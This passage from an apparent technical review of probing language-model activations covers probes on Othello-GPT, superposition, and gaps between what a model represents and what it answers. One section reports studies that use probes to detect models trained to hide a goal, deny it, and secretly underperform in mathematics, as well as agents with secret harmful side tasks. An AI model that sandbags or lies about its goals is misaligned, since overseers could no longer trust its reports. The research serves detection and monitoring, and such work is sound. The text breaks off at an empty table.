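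Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes had an error of at least 20.4%, not much better than their 26.7% on an untrained network. Two-layer probes reduced the error to 1.7%. On the untrained network, whose activations hold only a scrambled record of the moves, the two-layer probes' error was at least 25.4%. Their low error on the trained network therefore came mostly from what training had added to the representation. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

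A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same network with different labels in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players in turn, so they labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
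| Two-layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The colour labels had produced an exclusive-or problem. Let o be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when the product o·p is +1 and white when it is −1. A linear head that can read both o and p still can't multiply them, but it can recognise empty squares. Averaged over a game, a little under half of the squares are empty, so a head that got those right and guessed the colour of every disc would be about 73% accurate, close to the linear probe's 75.0%.

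One can recover the colours without a nonlinear head by fitting a linear head for "mine" and "yours" and swapping its answers whenever the record of moves shows that white is to move. In the three-part split of the loss, the colour labels had a large encoding gap for linear heads and the ownership labels had almost none, although the network and its activations were identical.

Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses these directions. They added the "mine" or "yours" vector for one square to the activations and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network made 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' more complicated editing method. A second group found the same linear encoding even in an Othello network with a single layer (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*,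 2023).

Linear decodability thus depends on the choice of label. Suppose that half of a set of logic questions ask whether a conclusion follows and the other half ask whether it fails to follow. If the model represents validity along one direction, a linear probe for validity will work well, but a linear probe for the correct word, YES or NO, will struggle because that word depends on the product of validity and the question's wording. Before choosing a larger head, it makes sense to check whether the label combines a simpler property with something already known, such as the wording. Trying many versions of a label is a form of fitting, so the version that works best needs a fresh test set.

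### What nonlinear heads gain in current language models

These exceptions show that encoding gaps exist, but not how large they are for labels that people actually need. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, compared heads that classify prompts as harmful or harmless, using about 69,000 labelled prompts for training. Their own design extends the linear score with higher powers:

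score = w₀ + w·z + Σ λ(u·z)² + Σ λ(u·z)³ + …

Here z is the average activation over the prompt, and each term has its own direction u and weight λ. Squaring u·z creates products of pairs of z's entries, which a linear head lacks and would need to solve the exclusive-or problem. The version in the table goes up to the fifth power. The scores are F1 scores on test prompts. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the head flags.

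| Model | Linear | MLP | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The largest gain over the linear head was 1.35 points. On validation prompts, which came from the same pool as the training prompts, the MLP's advantage was larger, at 0.5 to 2.0 points. For Qwen3 30B, an advantage of 1.8 points on validation prompts disappeared on the test prompts. Both the linear and the MLP heads lost about 10 to 13 points between validation and test, so the change of data mattered far more than the type of head. The gap between heads can be larger than average on particular categories of harm, though, where Oldfield and colleagues report that the polynomial head was up to 10% more accurate than the linear one in some models.

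The polynomial's first two terms are exactly the linear head, and Oldfield and colleagues computed the higher powers only for prompts on which the score so far was uncertain. This often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear head, so most prompts evidently didn't need the nonlinear terms.

A harder task produced a larger gap between linear and nonlinear probes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 152,980 transcripts to recognise statements that a model believes to be false. They tested the probes on AI agents with secret instructions to pursue a harmful side task. After each step, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". On most of the larger models, four probe designs had AUCs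 within 0.05 of each other. But on Kimi K3, linear probes reached 0.89 and MLP probes 0.94. Two more elaborate designs reached 0.98, but they also combined information from several layers and tokens, so their lead can't be attributed to nonlinear encoding alone.

Agarwal (2026) used far fewer examples in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, training probes on 900 dishes and testing them on 100 others. From the last token of a recipe request, the probes had to predict which of five ingredients, such as garlic and butter, Llama 3.1 8B would leave out of its recipe. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient gives 77.4% accuracy.

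| Layer | Linear | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| 16 | 79.4% | 82.6% |
| 24 | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| 32 (last) | 68.4% | 78.4% |

The linear probe scored ten points below the MLP at the last layer, probably because of overfitting or poor training, which belongs to the readout gap. Agarwal interprets the difference as a less linear organisation, but the linear probe also did nine points worse than a rule that ignores the representation and that a linear head can reproduce with its bias alone. With 4,097 parameters per ingredient and only 900 dishes, a linear head can fit any labelling of the training data. The MLP has about a million parameters and could have overfitted too, so its better score may be due as much to its training settings as to its architecture. The two-point difference at layer 24 is a more plausible estimate of the gain from nonlinearity, although on 500 predictions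 it amounts to only 11 more correct ones.

### What a richer head costs

A richer head has many more values to set. For Llama 3.2 3B, the linear head on harmful prompts has 3,073 values, while the fifth-degree polynomial has about 790,000. Oldfield and colleagues didn't test small training sets, but they expect nonlinear heads to need stronger regularisation on them to avoid overfitting. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes were still improving at about 153,000 transcripts. This evidence gives no reason to expect an MLP to help with only 200 labelled mistakes.

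Learning curves for both heads show whether the MLP's extra flexibility is worth having. If the linear head's loss levels off well above the MLP's, the difference is probably an encoding gap. But the MLP may be doing some of the computation itself, such as learning which combinations of words make a prompt harmful. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that the model already represented the answer than a linear head's success would be.

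### Decoders that answer in words

The most flexible head is another language model. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to take another model's activations as part of its input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need new labels for every property, because the question specifies what to look for. The concern that a probe might do the task itself applies most to an activation oracle, because it has extensive world knowledge and can reason.

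Such a decoder can answer correctly in three ways. It may infer the answer from the question alone, in which case it will give the same answer when it receives activations from an unrelated text. It may recover the original text from the activations and draw its own conclusion, and the baseline for this is a language model that receives only the text. Or it may report something the first model computed, but there is reason to think so only if it does better than it does with unrelated activations and better than the text-only model.

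The sharpest test uses cases where the text is identical but the right answer differs. Hollinsworth and colleagues built such a test for probes, using models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Two of these models denied having the same goal, but only one was lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a judge who saw only the text could do no better than guess. A probe that read the activations separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.995. Researchers could test an activation oracle the same way, but they would also need a test within a single model, because two separately trained models may differ in ways unrelated to lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared true and false denials within each of eight models, and their probe's AUC was above 0.9 for five of them.

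For one of the eight models, which was trained to underperform secretly in mathematics, the probe's AUC was only 0.63. After checks that included activation oracles, the researchers concluded that the model may not believe it has this goal when it is only answering a question about the goal. Agreement between an oracle and a probe is limited support for this conclusion, because both read the same activations and could share an error. The probe's AUC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour, which is stronger evidence.

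One can also ask the original model, so that its own remaining layers act as the decoder. Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would personally use, and its answers predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, better than any of the probes. In the hidden-goal tests, the model's own preference between admitting and denying a lie had a median AUC of 0.913, about the same as the probe's 0.908. These scores don't show that the model was reporting a stored fact, because it could answer the ingredient question by starting to plan the recipe again, which would predict its behaviour just as well.

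## What if the information is spread over many directions, positions or layers?

A new final head can use only what reaches the last layer's vector at the last position of the prompt. But the information a decision needs may be mixed with other information across many directions of that vector, or be at other positions in the prompt or in earlier layers.

### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. When the features were usually present, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.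 Storing more features than there are dimensions is called *superposition*.

Features in superposition have overlapping directions, which causes *interference*. If each feature fᵢ adds a multiple of its direction wᵢ to the representation h, a linear head v computes

v·h = f₁(v·w₁) + f₂(v·w₂) + f₃(v·w₃) + …

A head v for feature 1 needs a large v·w₁ and a product near zero with every other feature's direction. Suppose that "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). Scoring along the "cat" direction then gives 0.6 for a happy text without a cat. The head v = (1, −0.75) removes this interference, giving 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use the same pair of features in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* to show that the best direction for reading a feature can differ from the direction that stores it.

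When five features share a plane, linear heads can't remove all the interference, but fitted heads do much better than heads that each use their feature's own direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate the total squared error for a regular pentagon of independent features, each with a variance of 1. The error is 7.5 if each head uses its feature's own direction, 5 if the heads ignore the representation and always predict the average, and 3 for the best linear heads.

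Reading a single neuron, meaning one entry of the vector, often works even worse. Suppose that f₁ has the direction (1, 1) and f₂ has (1, −1). The first neuron holds f₁ + f₂ and the second holds f₁ − f₂, so neither neuron alone identifies a feature, but the linear head (0.5, 0.5) recovers f₁ exactly. As Shi and colleagues point out, this isn't superposition, because the two directions are orthogonal and just don't line up with the neurons. Failing to find a "cat neuron" is therefore weak evidence that a full linear head would fail.

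Whether a linear head seems to fail can depend on how it is scored, because a head with a low R² can still make good yes/no decisions. Shi and colleagues store two features, each present with probability p, in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear prediction of f₁ has an R² of only ½, while a ReLU decoder reaches 0.95 for p = 0.05. But the rule "f₁ is present if h > 0.5" is wrong only when both features are present, which happens in 1 in 400 cases at that p.

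### How many features fit?

Garg and colleagues asked how wide a vector has to be to store m features, of which at most k are active in any text. Each feature has one fixed linear head, which must recover its value to within ε for every possible combination of active features. They proved that a width d proportional to k² log m is enough, and that d must be at least proportional to (k²/log k)·log(m/k).

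The first result follows from choosing the directions at random, with every entry equal to +1/√d or −1/√d. If no two directions have a dot product above ε/k, then k active features together shift any score by less than ε. The probability that a given pair breaks this limit is at most 2·exp(−dε²/2k²). With about m²/2 pairs, a suitable set of directions exists once d is slightly above

d = 4k² ln m / ε²

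Garg and colleagues establish the lower limit by showing that in a narrower vector, some head must pick up interference of more than ε/k from at least 2k other features. At least k of these shift the score the same way, so when they are all active, the error exceeds ε.

If the decoder may be nonlinear, a width proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. The classical decoder, basis pursuit, finds the feature values that could have produced h and have the smallest sum of absolute values. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each linear head doesn't help much, because the lower limit for linear heads still applies. Garg and colleagues leave the question open for two-layer networks, so an MLP head may or may not do better.

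The table uses ε = 0.5, which is precise enough to tell a 0 from a 1. The nonlinear result has no stated constant, so the last column gives only its growth rate.

| Features active at once | Width for 1 million features, linear | Width for 1 billion features, linear | Nonlinear width for 1 million features, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,540 | 5,310 | 1 |
| 8 | 14,100 | 21,200 | 1.9 |
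| 16 | 56,600 | 84,900 | 3.6 |

A state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so it could hold a million features with four active at once. Holding a thousand times as many features requires a state only 1.5 times as wide, but doubling the number of active features requires one four times as wide.

These guarantees are for the worst combination of features, and Shi and colleagues note that average accuracy can behave differently. With random directions, interference from different features mostly cancels. If 100 features are active in a vector of 4,096 numbers, the typical interference is √(100/4,096), or about 0.16, and a threshold of 0.5 misjudges a given feature in roughly 0.07% of cases. Repairing a single decision also takes only one clean direction. Superposition alone is therefore a weak reason to expect a refitted linear head to fail. But it can destroy information. For example, if three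 features have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, all three together add up to zero, and no decoder can tell that case from a text with none of them.

### The text and the place where the answer forms

In many prompts, the evidence comes before the question. Attention then has to carry the evidence to later positions before the last one produces an answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied this step in six open models: Gemma 3 4B and 12B, Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. Each was available as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as a post-trained assistant.

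The models had to classify German texts (300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries) as written by a human or an AI. Laubrock scored both the probes and the models' own margins with d′ = √2·z(AUC), where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Guessing gives 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives 1, and a negative value means the texts are ranked the wrong way round.

Probes at the last position, two thirds of the way through the network, had median d′ values of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The margins of the post-trained models ranged from −1.01 to 0.68. On the same prompt, post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). A new threshold can't correct this, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so the models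 weren't using ordinary cues of vocabulary and style.

Laubrock then moved probes between the base and post-trained versions. Over the text, this lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. Many of these probes were at their maximum score, which would hide small changes, but the harder chat messages gave a similar result. At the last position, d′ fell by 0.7 to 1.9 on average in the upper third of the network for these texts. New probes fitted to the post-trained models still worked there, but in four of the six model families they did worse than in the base model on at least one set of texts. The largest drop was 0.90, for Gemma 3 4B on the textbook summaries. OLMo 2 showed no such drop.

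To find where the change acted, Laubrock copied internal states from one version of a model into the other. On the summaries, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43, and the version after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, had a d′ of −0.04. At layer 16 of 32, copying the fine-tuned states over the text into the base model left its d′ at 0.43, while copying those over the question and answer cue lowered it to −0.42. In lower layers, the text states accounted for part of the difference in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2.

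Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes at the last position identified the true statements perfectly in every base model, with a d′ of 4.54, the maximum. The base models' answers had a d′ of only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. Supervised fine-tuning raised these values to 3.36 and 4.54.

Laubrock describes these as changes in "readout", but the term covers everything the model does with the text after encoding it, including attention in the middle layers. The last matrix is only a small part of this processing.

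| What Laubrock found | What a new final head could do |
|---|---|
| Over the text, old probes still work | Nothing directly, since the head has no access to those positions |
| At the last position, old probes fail but refitted ones work | Probably repair the decision |
| At the last position, refitted probes also do worse than before | Not recover the lost part, if the head is linear |
| For negated statements, probes are perfect and some answers poor | Probably repair the decision |

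The repairs in the table are predictions, because Laubrock probed layers before the last and didn't replace any model's head. The new head would also need suitable examples, because probes fitted to simple statements in the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models ranked negated statements the wrong way round, with d′ values of −1.28 and −1.43.

Laubrock also fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with low-rank adapters on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 correctly labelled news articles. Its d′ rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the summaries, compared with −0.06 and 0.03 when the labels were random. On the chats it fell to −0.58, because some properties that indicate AI writing in the news indicate human writing in chats. The results of probes over the text hardly changed. The adapters altered layers throughout the network, so the experiment doesn't show that a new head would have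 been enough.

### Where a word's spelling sits

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, separated the information a model stores with a word from the information that appears only when someone asks about the word. They used 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt only mentioned a word, as in 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' Another asked for a property of the word, such as its last letter. They tested linear probes on words that weren't in the training data and measured how far accuracy rose above a floor set by predictors that used only simple facts, such as the word's length.

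At the word's own tokens, the probes for the last letter scored 31 percentage points above the floor on average. About 73% of this signal was already in the token embedding, before any layer had processed it, and the signal didn't grow reliably with model size. At the answer position, accuracy first peaked about 10% of the way through the network, and this peak was similar in all models. Accuracy rose again past the halfway point, and rose much further in larger models.

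In Qwen3-0.6B, the probe scored 25.7 points above the floor at the answer position and 30.7 points above it at the word itself. In phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it scored 43.4 points above the floor at the answer position and 34.4 at the word. Qwen3-0.6B had apparently not brought all the information to the answer position in a linearly readable form. But some of the signal at the word may come from token identity, because a new word can end in a token that the probe has already seen. Probes found almost no information about word length at the word's tokens but reached 38 points above the floor at the answer position.

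Acharya and colleagues also measured the *probe–output gap*, the probe's accuracy minus that of the model's own answers, with three worked examples in the prompt. For the last letter, the gap shrank from 42 points in the smallest models to 1 point in the largest. But the probes in the largest models were 99 to 100% accurate, which left them almost no room to stay ahead as the answers improved. When the gap was measured in log odds, which stretch differences near 100%, its correlation with model size weakened from −0.81 to −0.31 and was no longer statistically significant. The gap narrowed for word length, widened for naming the letter before a given letter, and stayed at about 10 to 15 points for two counting tasks. None of these other trends remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. A larger model therefore may not close the gap.

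The best layer also depends on the property. In *Probe, Don't Prompt* (2026), the first layers worked better than the middle ones for finding the name of a news source in a query, probably because the name appears literally in the text. For language models across many tasks, Odonnat and colleagues recommend the normalised state just before the MLP, 60% of the way through the network. This fixed choice recovered 86% of the average gain from the best location, which they picked using the test results. Their probes used the average over all the text's tokens, so even their final-layer baseline isn't the single vector that a language model's head receives.

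### Heads that take in more than one vector

A head can combine positions by *pooling*. Mean pooling averages the scores of all tokens, which for a linear head is the same as scoring the average vector. An attention-pooled head also learns which tokens to use:

score = Σⱼ aⱼ(v·hⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₗ exp(q·hₗ)

Here hⱼ is the state at token j, and training sets both q and v. Suppose one of 200 tokens has a score v·h of 5 and the others have 0. Mean pooling gives a score of 0.025. If q·h is 8 at that token and 0 elsewhere, attention pooling gives the token 94% of the weight, and the pooled score is 4.7.

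A linear probe can then miss much of the information. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), an attention-pooled probe predicted a model's final answer from its written reasoning with 88.0% accuracy, compared with 31.9% for a linear probe and 28.2% for an attention-pooled probe trained on random labels. The low linear score suggests that no single direction holds the answer at every token. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a direction fitted at the last token likewise didn't transfer to scoring every token.

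But learned pooling isn't always better. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) described each state by its distances to 600 reference examples. Attention pooling did consistently worse than mean pooling on these features, but the two performed similarly on ordinary activations from the same models.

Head2Toe (2022), as Odonnat and colleagues describe it, combined representations from intermediate layers and gained most on data far from the network's training data. More recent gains from combining layers vary. *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports gains of 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points over the best single layer. In *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), a multi-layer head for detecting harmful behaviour by AI agents improved on an ensemble of probes by less than one point and took more resources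 to run. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that adding a third adjacent layer improved results by less than the measurement uncertainty.

An attention-pooled head for states of 4,096 numbers needs only 8,192 values and takes little compute to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out that the head can keep the numerator and the denominator as running sums and add one term to each for every new token, rather than repeat the whole calculation.

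Joining the states of 32 layers is more demanding, because a linear head then has 131,073 parameters and can fit random labels on well over 100,000 examples. Storing one state takes about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, but storing all positions and layers of a 500-token prompt takes 131 megabytes. For 1,200 such prompts, that is 157 gigabytes, compared with about 10 megabytes for the final vectors alone.

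Changing the prompt can also bring more information to the last position. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) added a suffix to inputs before probing them for malicious content, and results improved for 110 of 120 combinations of head and suffix. Like any added tokens, the suffix changes the representations, so this isn't a readout-only correction.

### From decodable to repairable

A probe that succeeds over the text or in a middle layer shows that the information is present there. It doesn't show that attention carried the information to the last position, or that later layers kept it in a usable form. Training shapes the final vector to predict the next token, so a property that doesn't help with that may never reach it. Changing only the final head may therefore fail even when a probe can decode the property elsewhere in the model.

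Measuring how much a new final head could improve accuracy requires fitting it to the final vector, using the same training labels and held-out questions as for the other probes. Suppose a model answers 60% of yes/no questions correctly, a linear probe on the final vector reaches 70%, and a linear probe on a middle layer reaches 90%. A new linear head on the final vector should then gain about 10 points. Gaining the other 20 would require a head that also takes earlier states as input, a nonlinear head if the information is still in the final vector, or a change to the network.

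## When a probe is right and the model is wrong, where is the fault?

If a probe finds the right answer inside a model that gives the wrong one, the model may have a badly placed threshold, a head that reads the wrong direction, or later layers that don't pass the information to the head. A new head can correct the threshold or the direction, but it can't recover information that doesn't reach it.

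### From the final state to the answer

For a yes/no question, a language model computes its final state h, then the logits s, then the margin m, and then the answer. Each of these is a function of the one before, so the data processing inequality applies at every step:

H(Y|h) ≤ H(Y|s) ≤ H(Y|m) ≤ H(Y|answer)

Here Y is the correct answer. An ideal observer, who makes the best possible use of the available numbers, can lose information about Y but never gain any along this chain. Villuri and colleagues apply the chain only to forced choices between YES and NO, because free text may contain neither word.

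Computing the full list of logits from h usually loses no information. In Qwen3-0.6B, the unembedding matrix turns 1,024 numbers into 151,669, and as long as its columns are linearly independent, one can calculate h exactly from the logits. The loss comes from keeping only two of the logits, then only their difference, and finally only the sign of that difference, which is a single bit.

Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues studied this loss in three models that answer questions about images (*What do your logits know?*, 2026). They asked the models whether an image contained a certain object, then fitted probes to the logits. The logits for "yes" and "no" held mainly information that affected the answer, such as how much noise they had added to the image. Probes given more of the logits could also recover details the question hadn't mentioned, such as the size and material of a blue sphere.

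The inequalities hold only for ideal observers. A fitted probe on h can do worse than one on the margin, because it must estimate many more values. A probe on a middle layer isn't part of the chain, since the chain starts at the final state.

### A constant answer with informative scores

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example in which the whole loss happens at the last step. The label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the final state is Y, and the scores for the two answers are 0 and Y − 2.

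| Y | Score for answer 0 | Score for answer 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 (right) |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 (wrong) |

The answer is always 0, so it carries no information about Y. A probe on the final state is always right, including when the model is wrong. The head keeps the information, because the score for answer 1 is −2 when the label is 0 and −1 when it is 1. Choosing answer 1 whenever its score is above −1.5 makes every answer right. In the chain, the first three entropies are 0 and the last is 1 bit. The model's own probabilities have an average loss of 1.04 bits, all of which is readout gap.

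The example also shows why a probe's accuracy on the model's errors can mislead. Every error has the label 1, so a rule that ignores the input and always answers 1 gets them all right too. Likewise, Qwen3-0.6B errs only on invalid conclusions, so always answering NO would be right on all of its errors. A probe needs to be tested on all the questions, or at least compared with such a constant rule.

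### Where Qwen3-0.6B loses the verdict

Villuri and colleagues built their 1,200 logic questions from 30 proof structures, each written out on 20 topics. They paired every set of premises with its true conclusion and a false one that differed by a single edit, usually a reversal such as adding "not". They fitted each probe and threshold on 29 structures and tested it on the remaining one.

| Method, Qwen3-0.6B | AUC | Accuracy |
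|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 0.5 | 50.0% |
| The margin with one fitted threshold | 0.887 | 81.0% |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 0.893 | 81.4% |
| A linear probe on layer 18 | 0.964 | 89.8% |
| Reasoning in writing for up to 2,048 tokens | – | 90.2% |

The margin was positive on every question, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The fitted threshold was 2.93, where the model gives YES a probability of 95%.

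The AUC also tells us how much a new threshold can achieve. If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions follow normal distributions with the same spread, and both kinds are equally common, the best threshold has an accuracy of

Φ(z(AUC)/√2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function and z is its inverse. For an AUC of 0.887 this gives 80%, close to the measured 81%, and for the probe's 0.964 it gives 90%. An AUC for the margin is therefore enough to predict roughly what moving the threshold will gain.

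The four worked examples had much the same effect as the fitted threshold. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the AUC on the same questions hardly changed (0.880 without examples and 0.893 with them). The order of the questions changed somewhat (the rank correlation between the two sets of margins was 0.79). Written reasoning did better than any threshold on the original margin could, so it must have added computation.

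Wording has a large effect on the offset. Across 90 combinations of five models, different phrasings and different pairs of answer words, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. This is partly arithmetic, because a model that always gives the same answer must score 50% on balanced questions. It is more informative that, for a given model, the margin's AUC varied two to eight times less between wordings than accuracy did. The threshold has to be fitted again for each wording. When the offsets of two phrasings differed by two standard deviations, a threshold carried over from one to the other gave only 63 to 75% accuracy. Estimating the offset from prompts with meaningless placeholders also failed, giving 55.9% accuracy.

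Word overlap does not seem to fully explain the margin's AUC of 0.887, because a score based on how many words the conclusion shares with the premises reached only 0.759. But a probe that saw the conclusion without any premises reached 0.817, so many false conclusions were less plausible on their own. The best evidence for deduction comes from false conclusions that swap two roles and keep the same words. On these, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. Villuri and colleagues ran this comparison only for the probe, so the margin may follow plausibility more than the probe does.

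A new head may not be able to recover the probe's lead of 0.076 in AUC over the margin. The probe read layer 18 at the position of the answer token, whereas the head chooses the answer from the final state one position earlier. Probe AUC levelled off at 0.95 to 0.96 from layer 16 onwards, so much of the lead may remain in the final state, but testing this would require fitting a linear head there. The lead was smaller in larger models, at 0.010 for Qwen3-4B and 0.008 for Qwen3-8B, so a new head has less to recover in them. Using the margin with a fitted threshold gave the 8B model an accuracy of 94.2%, compared with 84.8% for its free text, mainly because a margin exists even when the written reply contains neither YES nor NO.

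### Three cases and two tests of them

Villuri and colleagues use only the AUC of the margin and the AUC of a probe to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might carry no information.

| Case | Margin | Probe | Predicted remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | Move the threshold |
| Misaligned direction | About 0.5 | High | A correction that uses the internal state |
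| Absent information | Low | Low | None |

The measurements don't fully support the conclusions in the last two rows. Information that a probe finds in a middle layer may never reach the final head. And when both measures are low, a nonlinear head might still extract the answer, or the model might compute it through written reasoning.

Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B a maze task to check that the method doesn't find hidden knowledge everywhere. An ant makes a series of moves from the origin, such as three units to the left, and the model has to judge a statement about where it ends up. Each false position was the true endpoint of another ant, so a probe that saw only the statement performed at chance, with an AUC of exactly 0.500. The model again answered YES every time.

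With four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, which is consistent with the information being absent. With two or three moves, they were 0.587 and 0.704, so by the formula above, the best threshold on the margin would be right about 56% of the time and the probe about 65%. Moving the threshold would barely help in this case, even though the model's answers look exactly like those on the logic questions.

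A different failure appeared when the answer words were arbitrary symbols. Asked to answer B if the conclusion followed and A if it didn't, Qwen3-4B had a margin AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, so it ranked nearly all the questions the wrong way round. Villuri and colleagues found that no threshold could repair this and classified it as a failure to connect the verdict to the symbols. A readout-only correction can still fix it, because reversing the sign of the margin raises the AUC to 0.97, and a few labelled questions are enough to detect the reversal. The sign would need checking for every prompt format, because it depends on the order of the options.

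### Does the final state hold more than the logits?

One can test directly whether the head discards information by fitting one decoder to the final state and another to the logits of the candidate answers, then comparing their losses on new questions. If the state decoder is reliably better, some information was lost between the final state and those logits.

Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this test on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. Each prompt assigned tasks to six names, followed by distracting text and a question about one name's task. There were 25 possible tasks, and the test prompts were worded differently from the training prompts. On the 193 questions that the fully trained model got wrong, the logit decoder's log loss minus the state decoder's was −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.179 to 0.162. This result gives no evidence that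 the final state held more information than the candidate logits.

The test was weak, however, because neither decoder worked well. On these questions the state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%, while guessing at random among the six listed tasks would be right 16.7% of the time. At an early checkpoint the logit decoder's loss was 1.811 lower than the state decoder's. An ideal decoder of the state could never do worse than one of the logits, so this difference must come from fitting. With only 20 training examples for each possible task, a decoder of the much longer state vector can easily overfit.

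In the same model, a probe's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of layer. In a separate experiment, a probe on the final layer was right about 38% of the time, and a probe on the best layer was 32 percentage points more accurate.

Six other models had to track the value of a variable through a Python program. When they answered wrongly, probes recovered the correct value far more often than chance. The recovered value was the model's second choice in 29 to 41% of cases, and the probe didn't beat a reading of the logits in any of the six models, so its success doesn't show that the models held information missing from their logits.

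### Swapping the head and keeping the state

Another way to locate a fault is to keep the state fixed and change only the head. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, did this with checkpoints of Pythia models. They took the final state from training step t and the unembedding matrix from another step r, and computed the margin between a correct word and a wrong one:

m(t, r) = h(t) · (w_correct(r) − w_wrong(r))

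For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", an early state of Pythia-1B gives "is" a higher probability than "are" with its own head, but a lower one with the finished model's head. The state is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the head.

By training step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe classified the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly. The model's own head still predicted the verb form at chance, and so did the best head from any other intermediate checkpoint. A refitted linear head would have worked, because the probe read the same final state as the head.

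He and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch between the direction that separates singular from plural and the directions of the answer words. Their results don't fully establish this, because they scored the heads by accuracy rather than by the AUC of the margin. A head would also get 50% if its threshold were misplaced so that it always scored "is" above "are".

Some later heads did help earlier states. On states of Pythia-1B from step 1,000, the finished model's head raised accuracy on verb forms from 80.0% to 92.5%. When the researchers first rotated that head to match the early one, accuracy dropped to 56.6%. The gain therefore depended on the final head's exact orientation and doesn't show that its arrangement of words was better in general. The evidence for a better arrangement is stronger in next-word prediction on ordinary text. There, the head from step 1,000 lowered the loss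 on states from step 256 by 1.50 nats, or about 2.2 bits, and later heads kept an advantage after the rotation.

To find out whether slow learning in the head causes such gaps, He and colleagues trained small models that differed in how fast the head learned. They compared how well a probe and the model's own output predicted how common the next word would be. The gap closed by step 1,024 in most runs, but only by step 2,048 when the head learned at a quarter of the normal rate. The final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. The lag therefore occurs mostly early in training and gives little reason to expect a similar gap in a finished model.

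### Three studies that blame the output step

Three other studies found that probes were much more accurate than finished models' answers, and concluded that the fault lay at the output. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested models on who is to leave in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) asked video language models how many times an action repeats. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) posed causal questions about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer.

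A study that finds a probe right where the model is wrong needs a margin baseline to tell a misplaced threshold from a misaligned direction. It has to report how well the model's own scores rank the cases, and how accurate the model's answers become when one adds a fitted constant to those scores.

| Task and models | Answers | Probe | What the probe reads | Margin baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
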